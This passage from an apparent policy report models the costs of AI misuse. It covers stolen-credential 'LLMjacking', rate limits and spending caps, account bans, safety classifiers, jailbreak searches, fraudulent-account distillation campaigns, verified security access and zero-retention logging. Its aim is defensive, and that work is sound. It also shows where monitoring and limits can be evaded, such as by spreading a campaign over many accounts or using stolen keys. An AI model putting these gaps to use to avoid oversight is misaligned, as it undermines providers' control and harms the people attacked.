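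The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they had enough detail about, and a Claude model graded the users' skill, so the results may not represent attackers in general. The study also measured risk rather than spending.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. One of its cases is a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. But some skill still helps, since the highest-scoring attacker in the study by Guru and colleagues had built software that let the model run long stretches of an intrusion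 by itself.

Access to the target can matter more than money or skill. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, the model starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. The man who sold the exploit components needed no research budget because his job gave him access to them. RAND puts such insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups, which have far more money, because defending against either takes a similar effort.

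### A laboratory trial with novices

Physical work is the constraint with the best evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

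The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group also succeeded about six days sooner. Combining the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit both a slight handicap and a substantial benefit.

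The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people finished. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Participants with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

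Part of the difficulty was checking the models' answers. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models made their first requests sooner than the other group but asked for the correct materials about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual techniques.

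The trial provides little evidence about the effect of spending, because the researchers let participants choose how much to use the models. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $56 at Fable 5.2's output price. Each participant's 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that labor would cost $3,120, more than 50 times as much as the tokens. The laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided, would add to the cost.

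These results apply to novices who asked mid-2025 models for help. They don't show what a trained biologist could do, or what current models could do with a budget of thousands of dollars per question. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial shows that a low token bill doesn't make a biological project cheap or likely to succeed. For such projects, evaluators should estimate how many physical attempts the attacker could make and use that number as M.

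### Inference that someone else pays for

All the budgets above assume that the attacker pays. In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen credentials to target ten cloud-hosted AI services. They intended to sell the access to other criminals while the account owner paid the bill. Sysdig calls this "LLMjacking". Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described an increase in these attacks. The motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people whom providers had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4495*.

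Some of these attacks could cost the victim more than $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig research reported by CyberInsider. The figure is a 2024 estimate of potential cost, and Sysdig sells products that protect against such attacks. Still, $100,000 would pay for about 1,270 of the $79 runs, or for the whole $85,000 campaign. An amateur with access to such an account for one day could run a campaign that the table above puts beyond a skilled individual.

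Stolen access usually takes effort to steal or money to buy from a reseller. The effective price is that effort or money divided by the amount of usage the attacker gets before losing access. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker pays $500 for each stolen account and gets $20,000 of usage from it, which is 2.5% of the list price. The $85,000 campaign would then take five accounts and cost $2,500, which an OC2 actor could easily afford.

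If tokens are nearly free, the profit test also changes, and even the fifth step of the search, with its expected gain of $600 against the smaller target, may be worth taking. The attacker also has no reason to save tokens by using the cache or stopping runs early, so a campaign may use far more than an estimate for a paying customer would suggest.

An attacker who hijacks a server with AI chips and runs an open-weight model on it also leaves the owner to pay for the hardware and electricity. The attacker pays no provider for inference and is limited by how much work the machine can do before the owner notices.

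Theft removes only the cost of tokens or computing. The attacker still has to check the results and may need laboratory work or access to the target. Evaluators should therefore report the number of tokens and the running time as well as the price, so that readers can work out how many stolen accounts the campaign would need and for how long.

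## What rate limits and account caps add

An attacker using a closed model can consume tokens only as fast as the provider allows, no matter who pays for them. Rate limits and account caps (usually a monthly limit on an account's spending) can slow a large campaign considerably, but they hardly affect a single long run. They also add little to the attack's cost while new accounts are cheap.

### How the limits work

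Providers usually limit both requests and tokens per minute, and reject further requests from a customer who reaches either limit. Anthropic sets separate token limits for input and output, while OpenAI sets one limit for all tokens. Some limits apply per day.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the company's use of a token bucket. Suppose an account may use 2 million tokens a minute and its bucket holds one minute's worth. The bucket refills continuously at about 33,000 tokens a second. After a quiet spell, the customer can use all 2 million at once but then has to keep to the refill rate. Bursts therefore help a customer with uneven demand but make almost no difference to a campaign that lasts for days. Bursts may also be smaller than this, because Anthropic sometimes enforces a limit over seconds instead of a minute.

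Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes about two and a half hours to get from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute.

Usage tiers raise the limits as a customer builds up a history of payments or use. Subscribers instead pay a flat fee for an allowance, which is weekly for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

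A provider could also limit how much the model reasons or how long a run lasts. But customers choose the reasoning effort on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the rate limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish don't cap run length.

### Published limits in late 2026

The table shows OpenAI's limits for its Astra models on 24 November 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 on 1 December and Google's for its Gemini models on 27 July. Anthropic's token limits are presumably listed in the same order as its tiers.

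| Provider and tier | What the customer needs | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and good standing | $500 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and good standing | $1,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
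| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and good standing | $200,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| Google Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | Shown in the customer's account |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | Shown in the customer's account |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Shown in the customer's account |

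New Anthropic customers may start below these levels, in an Evaluation tier. The limits for Claude Opus 5.5, which is cheaper than Fable 5.2, are two and a half to four times as high. Google also caps spending in any ten-minute period at $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on the two tiers above it. At $200 every ten minutes, an $85,000 campaign would take about three days.

Limits can change quickly. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed a $100 monthly cap for customers who had paid $5 and required $1,000 in payments for the $200,000 cap. By late November, customers who had paid $5 could spend $500 a month, and $500 of credit was enough for the highest cap.

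### What providers built the limits for

OpenAI says it sets rate limits to prevent misuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its computers. Its example of misuse is flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, not seeking harmful output. Anthropic also cites misuse and capacity, along with unintentional overspending, and says its low starting limits for new customers help prevent fraud and abuse.

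Google introduced its ten-minute spending limits to protect customers from unexpected charges. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents the monthly caps as cost control too. Customers can also set their own caps, but PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that these take effect about ten minutes late. That delay matters more to a customer worried about an unexpectedly large bill than to a provider trying to slow a campaign that lasts for weeks.

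Limits designed to protect capacity mainly need to prevent peaks in demand. A patient attacker can stay below such a limit day and night and still use a very large number of tokens over a month. For example, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 2.9 billion a day.

### How long a campaign takes

If a rate limit is the only constraint, the time a campaign takes is:

Campaign time = tokens that count ÷ (limit per account × number of accounts)

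A campaign of 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens each uses 100 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute per account, it would take 50,000 minutes, or about 35 days, on one account and about 3.5 days on ten.

Some providers do not count cached input toward the limit. With one of these providers, if cached input makes up 96% of the total, only 4 billion tokens count, and one account needs 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

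When input and output have separate limits, the evaluator calculates the time needed for each and uses the longer one. In the illustrative run used for pricing, 97 million of the 100 million tokens are cache reads, 2 million are cache writes and 1 million are output. Anthropic counts cache writes toward the input limit, but not cache reads. At the lowest Fable 5.2 limits in the table, a campaign of 1,000 such runs would need 2.8 days for input and 6.9 days for output, so it would take 6.9 days. At the highest limits, it would take 21 hours.

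OpenAI's highest limit is nominally ten times Anthropic's highest input limit, but cached tokens may count towards it. Cable (2026) writes in *OpenAI API Rate Limits*, an article published by the software vendor Respan, that they count in full. If so, the same 1,000 runs would take 42 hours on OpenAI's Grow tier, twice as long as on Anthropic's highest tier. If cached tokens don't count, the runs would take 75 minutes, assuming the attacker could run enough agents at once.

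On the lower tiers, monthly spending caps are much more restrictive than rate limits. An account with a $500 cap that ran at the full rate would use up its monthly allowance in about an hour. The 1,000 runs cost about $79,000 on Fable 5.2, so that account would need about 13 years to complete them. Finishing within a month would take about 160 such accounts, or one with a $200,000 cap.

Delay matters little to someone who wants harmful information, but it hurts an intruder whose targets are being patched. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, a 35-day campaign loses about 23% of its targets, while a 33-hour campaign loses about 1%.

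### What a cap does to each kind of spending

The next table applies the published Fable 5.2 limits to four kinds of spending. The times are for one account and ignore the monthly cap, which is shown in the last column.

| Campaign | Bill | Time at the lowest limits | Time at the highest limits | Accounts needed in one month at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | $79 | Limit not reached | Limit not reached | 1 |
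| 10,000 short queries | $440 | 1.7 hours | 13 minutes | 1 |
| 10,000 queries with 10,000 more reasoning tokens each | $4,440 | 18 hours | 2.3 hours | 9 |
| 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens | $79,000 | 6.9 days | 21 hours | About 160 |

A single run stays below the limits because each step has to wait for the previous one. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, it produces 6,000 a minute, which is 6% of the lowest output limit. At that rate, the run's million output tokens take almost three hours. The run would have to grow to more than 600 million tokens before its bill passed $500.

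The campaign of short queries also fits within the lowest cap. A customer on that tier could try 10,000 variations of a refused request in an afternoon from a single account. Ordinary limits therefore don't prevent repeated attempts at this scale, at least once an account has moved beyond the starting limits for new customers.

A cap on run length would lower the chance that each run succeeds. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 25 million would have prevented every completion AISI has reported. But a provider may not be able to tell where a run begins and ends, because it usually sees only a series of separate requests. A cap is easier to enforce when the provider hosts the agent. Anthropic does this with Claude Managed Agents, but its published limits for that service restrict each customer's requests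 per minute, not the length of a session.

Caps on run length also do little on tasks where short runs sometimes succeed. In AISI's illustration, runs of 2 million tokens use fewer tokens per success than runs of 50 million if each run is an independent attempt at the same task. A cap of 2 million tokens per run would therefore still allow the method that uses fewer tokens.

### What a limit should count

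Anthropic said it stopped counting cached input toward Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate limit so that customers could do more work within the same limit. This makes sense for managing capacity, because reading from the cache takes much less computing than processing fresh text. But the limit then excludes most of what an agent reads, so it does less to slow misuse. In the example above, the change shortens the campaign from 35 days to 33 hours, a factor of 25.

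Providers should choose what a limit counts based on its purpose. A limit meant to slow down misuse should count cached input at least in part. As a precedent, in August 2025 Anthropic's Priority Tier, which gives customers reserved capacity, counted each cached token as a tenth of a token. If the hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute did the same, the campaign would take 4.7 days. Providers can also give output extra weight. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, counts each output token as ten. This slows short queries more than agent runs, because output makes up most of a short query's tokens.

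Limits over longer periods would restrict sustained use while still allowing short peaks. If a provider kept the limit of 2 million tokens a minute, including cached input, but added a daily limit of 200 million, a customer could still work at full speed for 100 minutes a day. The campaign would take 500 days on one account instead of 35.

Rate limits also have to cover batch processing, which providers often limit separately. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a single batch can contain 100,000 requests, ten times as many as the whole short-query campaign used. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the batch queue holds up to 3 million tokens on the Build tier and 15 billion on Grow.

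Dollar caps weight each kind of token by its price, but a fixed cap gets looser as prices fall. A $500 cap now allows six of the $79 runs. If the cost of the same capability fell tenfold in a year, it would allow 63. The provider would have to cut the cap to $50 to keep the restriction constant, but OpenAI raised its lowest paid cap fivefold in the autumn of 2026.

### What extra accounts cost

An attacker can shorten a campaign by using more accounts, so the money a cap adds depends on what each account costs. The proportional increase in the token bill is:

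Added cost = price of an account ÷ usage the attacker gets from it

If an account costs $50 and provides $500 of usage, the cap adds 10% to the attacker's inference bill. The account would have to cost $500 to double the bill. A lower cap or a ban raises that percentage by reducing the usage the attacker gets from each account. If each $50 account provides $20 of usage, the added cost is 250%.

The best public evidence on account prices concerns phone checks, in which a new user must enter a code sent to a phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge for passing such a check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was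 $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The university attributes Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". But when the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, purchases from one large seller worked 21% of the time, and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. At a 21% success rate, a $0.26 check costs about $1.24 per working account.

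OpenAI requires a phone check before a customer creates a first API key, the credential that lets software use its models. It no longer requires one for a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. On GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 illustrative runs cost about $99,000 and would need about 200 Build-tier accounts to finish in one month. Phone checks for those accounts would add about $50 at US prices, or about $250 at the lower success rate. Even at the Japanese price, they would add about $1,000, or 1% of the bill.

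These figures are a minimum for AI accounts. The Cambridge study covered social media and commercial platforms, not AI providers, and an account with an AI provider also requires a means of payment and someone's time to set it up. Either could cost much more than the phone check.

### Campaigns that used thousands of accounts

Anthropic's reports on distillation campaigns show that some organisations can run very large numbers of accounts. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, which Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 accounts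 at the same time.

Anthropic made a larger accusation four months later, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026. It wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same figures. They all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

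The Alibaba figures come to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. If each exchange was one request, an account could have sent all 1,150 in about a minute under the lowest request limits Anthropic published in December. They would have cost about $50 per account at 4.4 cents each, the price of the short queries in the table above. Exchanges in long agent sessions can cost more, but the operators probably had many more accounts than the limits required, perhaps because they expected to lose some to bans.

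A cap tight enough to affect such a campaign would also stop ordinary work. Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 13 exchanges a day to halve the total from the same accounts.

The number of accounts is weaker evidence about smaller attackers, because the accused are large or well-funded companies and a lone attacker may be unable to create or manage thousands of accounts. But a lone attacker also has less to spend. An attacker in RAND's lowest tier has a budget of $1,000 and could spend it in two months through one account with a $500 monthly cap.

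### The cost to legitimate heavy users

The main objection to tight caps is that many legitimate customers use as many tokens as an attacker would. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 costs about $0.70. Ten programmers who each ran four such sessions a day for 20 working days would spend $564 and exceed a $500 cap.

Limits affect security work more because defenders run the same kinds of tasks as attackers. An evaluator who made five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks, at AISI's average of about $10 a run, would spend about $3,550 on one model. The search of OpenBSD that found a critical flaw cost almost $20,000, or about 40 months of spending under a $500 monthly cap. On OpenAI's user forum in September 2026, a customer complained that a security scan with several agents had used up a new weekly allowance in about 44 minutes. Others said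 theirs had lasted eight hours or a day. These complaints show that allowances interrupt real work, but not how many customers are affected.

Providers usually offer tiered access. New customers start with a low cap and can get a higher one by building up a record or asking for a review. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly cap, and the customer arranges its limits with the company's account team. OpenAI similarly recommends that businesses building products on its models set a usage limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Most customers would then never notice the cap, and the provider would only have to review the few who reach it.

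How well tiered limits work against attackers depends on what a customer must do to move up a tier. OpenAI's top tier requires $500 in credit purchases, but an attacker with an $85,000 budget would spend that much on tokens anyway, so payment history shows mainly that a customer can pay. Paying more does not shorten Google's 30-day wait for Tier 3, but the wait also delays legitimate companies with urgent projects. Checking who customers are and what their work is for could better distinguish attackers from legitimate customers, but it costs the provider more and attackers can lie. After the distillation campaigns reported in February, Anthropic tightened verification for its education, security research and start-up programmes because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these programmes most often.

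## What monitoring, identity checks and bans add

Extra accounts cost an attacker little if each one lasts for months, but far more if the provider keeps closing them, because the attacker has to replace each lost account before carrying on. Monitoring determines how often the provider closes accounts, and identity checks raise the price of each replacement.

### The expected cost of an attempt

Suppose an attempt costs c in tokens and has a chance q of losing the account, and replacing the account costs A. The expected cost of an attempt is then:

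c + qA

A is the cost of replacing a banned account, including delay as well as money. If each attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban (q = 5%) and A = $20, bans add an average of $1 to every attempt. This raises the cost of a short query from one cent to $1.01, about a hundred times as much, but raises the cost of a 100-million-token run only from $85 to $86, or about 1%.

Bans therefore raise costs most for searches made up of many cheap attempts. At these values, the campaign of 10,000 short queries would lose about 500 accounts, raising its cost from $440 to $10,440. The campaign of 1,000 long runs would lose about 50 accounts, raising its cost from $85,000 to $86,000.

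| Chance of losing the account (q) | Replacement cost (A) | One-cent query | $85 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $0.03 | $85.02 |
| 5% | $20 | $1.01 | $86 |
| 5% | $500 | $25.01 | $110 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $100.01 | $185 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,000.01 | $1,085 |

Identity checks matter because they raise A, the cost of each account. If opening an account took only a phone check, A would be about $1 and bans would add only about five cents to each attempt. At $2,000 per account, even the long run costs more than twice as much as before.

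The cost per success is the cost per query, c + qA, divided by the success rate p. If 0.3% of the one-cent queries succeed, each success costs about $3 without bans and $337 with q = 5% and A = $20.

A long run probably has a higher q than a single query because any of its many requests can lead to a ban. If each of 200 requests had a 0.1% chance of causing one, the run would have an 18% chance of being banned. With A = $20, though, even the certain loss of an account would add only $20 to the $85. A ban hurts a long run more by ending it before it succeeds, so how quickly the provider acts matters more for long runs than the price of an account.

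An evaluator can measure q by having testers work on ordinary accounts and counting the bans. If the testers make 1,000 attempts without a ban, q is probably below 0.3%, by the same rule that applies to a series of failures. Tests on accounts exempt from bans cannot be used to measure q.

### Musser's model of propaganda costs

An early formal treatment of monitoring costs concerns propagandists who use a language model to write short social media posts. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, assumed that a person reviews every draft and that a share p of the drafts is usable. Each draft has a constant chance λ of detection. Each detection costs a penalty P, after which the propagandist regains access and continues. The expected bill for n usable posts is:

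(n/p) × (review labour + inference + λP)

The second bracket is the c + qA formula, with the reviewer's labour included in c. Musser assumed that regaining access takes a worker between half an hour and two hours. At the wages journalists had reported for Russian influence operations, the average penalty is $6.84.

In Musser's cost model, writing a post by hand costs about $0.44 on average. Monitoring that detects 0.1% of drafts adds less than a cent to the cost of each AI-written post, and Musser found that lower detection rates hardly affect the propagandist's decision. A 1% rate adds about seven cents. A 10% rate adds 68 cents, which is more than a handwritten post costs, so the propagandist stops using the language model and better detection adds no further cost.

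Monitoring can never add more to an attacker's costs than the attacker would lose by switching to the next best option. For a campaign of ten million posts, Musser estimated this maximum at just under $1 million to about $3.5 million, depending on how often the model's drafts are usable. The maximum fell below $250,000 if the propagandist could switch to an open model that performed 90% as well, since nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

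Musser presents the model as a first attempt. It uses 2023 prices and an assumed penalty. Wages also make up most of the propagandist's costs, whereas an automated search may need very little labour.

### Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time

The first layer of monitoring is a classifier, a system that screens each exchange and blocks those it rates as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two generations of the company's system. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and led to refusals of an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

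The newer system adds about 1% to computing costs. It screens all traffic with a probe that needs little computation because it reads signals the model already produces while processing an exchange. Only the exchanges the probe flags go to a second check, which needs more computation and considers the request and the reply together. Because a flag leads to this second check instead of a refusal, Anthropic can let the probe flag many harmless exchanges. In one month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

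Classifiers raise the attacker's bill by lowering p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the average chance of success, the first generation of classifiers would have raised the number of attempts per success from about 1.2 to 23. Those 23 attempts would cost only 23 cents at one cent each, but about $23 if account bans raised the cost of each attempt to $1.01. A classifier therefore deters cheap attempts much more when the provider also bans accounts.

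Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the newer system, made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. One discovery is not enough to estimate a reliable rate. That many attempts would cost about $2,000 at one cent each and about $200,000 at $1.01. At $100 an hour, the testers' time would have cost more than $170,000, so for people working by hand, labour can cost far more than tokens.

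### Patterns across many exchanges

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had got past two leading developers' safeguards for a few hundred dollars each, but had needed hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. Batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests or accounts, can detect a search that large even if no single request reveals it.

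It also helps with false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the rest. The classifier would produce 950 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so a provider that closed an account after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers.

Counting flags per account gives a much better basis for a ban. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless queries would receive half a flag on average and would have about a 0.02% chance of receiving five or more. An attacker who sends the same number and triggers a flag one time in ten would receive about 100. These figures assume that false flags fall at random, but they probably concentrate on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists.

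Providers also have to monitor what an account is doing. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study of 832 banned accounts discussed earlier, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Neither the number of techniques nor the means of access (chat window, coding agent or direct software access) predicted the risk. The more dangerous users tended to use the model in later stages of an intrusion and to build software that linked those stages together. A provider can see this only by examining a whole sequence of requests.

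### Linking accounts

An attacker who spreads a campaign over many accounts leaves fewer suspicious requests on each, so providers look for signs that the accounts are connected. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes using metadata and irregular activity to identify networks of accounts. It tries to trace each network to one organisation so that it can act against all the accounts involved.

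If the attacker loses k linked accounts with each detection, the expected cost of an attempt becomes c + qkA. With q = 5%, A = $20 and k = 100, bans would add an average of $100 to the cost of each attempt, compared with $1 if each detection led to the loss of only one account.

Large organisations can absorb even mass bans. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from the operation between May and July 2026. If those 5,000 were the only accounts lost, the operation lost about one account per 30,000 exchanges. Replacing them at $20 each would have cost about $100,000, or less than a tenth of a cent per exchange. At $1,000 each, it would have cost about three cents per exchange.

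### Human review and bans

People can review flagged accounts more carefully than a classifier can, but they can review only a limited number. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 1,300 people reviewing accounts for eight hours every day. So most of these bans were probably automatic, with human review reserved for serious cases and appeals.

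Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans may be higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal. The totals cover every kind of violation of Anthropic's terms, so they don't show how accurately the company identifies attackers.

An identity check can be a middle step between ignoring a flag and closing the account. Most customers never face one, but when Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail.

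### Verified access for security work

Legitimate and harmful requests are especially hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, so Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for customers they have verified. The table summarises the terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as of 2 December 2026 and those OpenAI published for its Daybreak programme at the end of November.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main conditions |
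|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; decision usually due within two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 users; background checks and evidence of security work; two-week target, currently exceeded |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Up to 25 users; in-depth review with the US government; no target date |
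| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Verification and review; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval; a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

The higher access tiers allow more security work. Anthropic's Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, only the Daybreak Red tier reduces refusals. Both companies prohibit malicious use in every tier.

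Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply to OpenAI go through a government ID check and "know your customer" screening. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These checks make a replacement account harder to obtain, because a banned attacker needs another identity that will pass.

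Some conditions raise A by adding delay as well as expense. A small testing firm that applies for Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. If Anthropic banned a sham firm that had met these conditions, the firm's owners would have to wait a year before reapplying through a newly registered company. A ban at that level of access can end a campaign even if the attacker has plenty of money.

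Identity checks do little against someone who steals a verified customer's access. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's verification programme currently requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the thieves to a week unless they could steal the replacement too. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows static or long-lived keys and requires sign-in methods that resist phishing.

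The same checks burden legitimate users. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification. A mistaken ban costs an honest customer more when A is higher.

### What Anthropic noticed in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

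Each task looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, the attack's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could work. Analysing activity over time can reveal a pattern that a check on a single exchange can miss.

Before the operation ended, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, it had used the model to extract and sort internal data. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams, so closing the group's accounts may not have ended those intrusions.

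The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the case on 13 November, about two months after the first detection. The response probably prevented some further intrusions, though nobody can say how many. It came too late for the organisations already breached.

A state service can easily replace an account at $20 or even $2,000. But the group also lost secrecy, because its targets learned of the attack and could look for intruders. For spies, the loss of secrecy may be the largest part of A, and a provider increases that loss by warning victims quickly.

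### How much happens before a ban

Some intrusions are over before a human investigation can begin. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one breach that took only hours from first access to large-scale data theft. In another, the attacker used a single stolen login credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The model provider could have stopped either breach only by blocking the attacker automatically.

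Rate limits can give monitoring more time. At the published limits for Claude Fable 5.2, 1,000 long runs take one account between 21 hours and 6.9 days. If the provider took three days to confirm misuse and close the account, the faster campaign would already have finished, but the slower one would be less than halfway through. A rate limit can therefore reduce the number of attempts an attacker completes even if it adds almost nothing to the token bill.

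Late detection is least useful when the attacker wants information. Closing the account prevents further questions, but the attacker keeps every answer already received.

### Privacy terms that restrict logging

Batch-level monitoring usually depends on records of earlier exchanges, which some business customers' terms prevent the provider from keeping. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction individually. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs.

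Anthropic initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was instead testing Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. By late November, OpenAI required this system for any zero-retention project that used GPT-6 Cyber.

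Anthropic has since announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The system was not yet generally available on 2 December. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention.

The restrictions also affect human review. In October, Anthropic wrote that its verification programme requires human review of automated flags by default, which Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations exempt from its data retention rule.

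An attacker with a consumer account doesn't benefit from these exceptions, because Anthropic retains inputs and outputs on its consumer plans. The risk is greater if the attacker steals a key from an organisation with zero retention or works inside one. An evaluator should estimate q separately for these accounts, because it may be much lower than on accounts with full logs. It is still unclear how much less the two new systems detect than full logging would.

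### Attackers who use several providers

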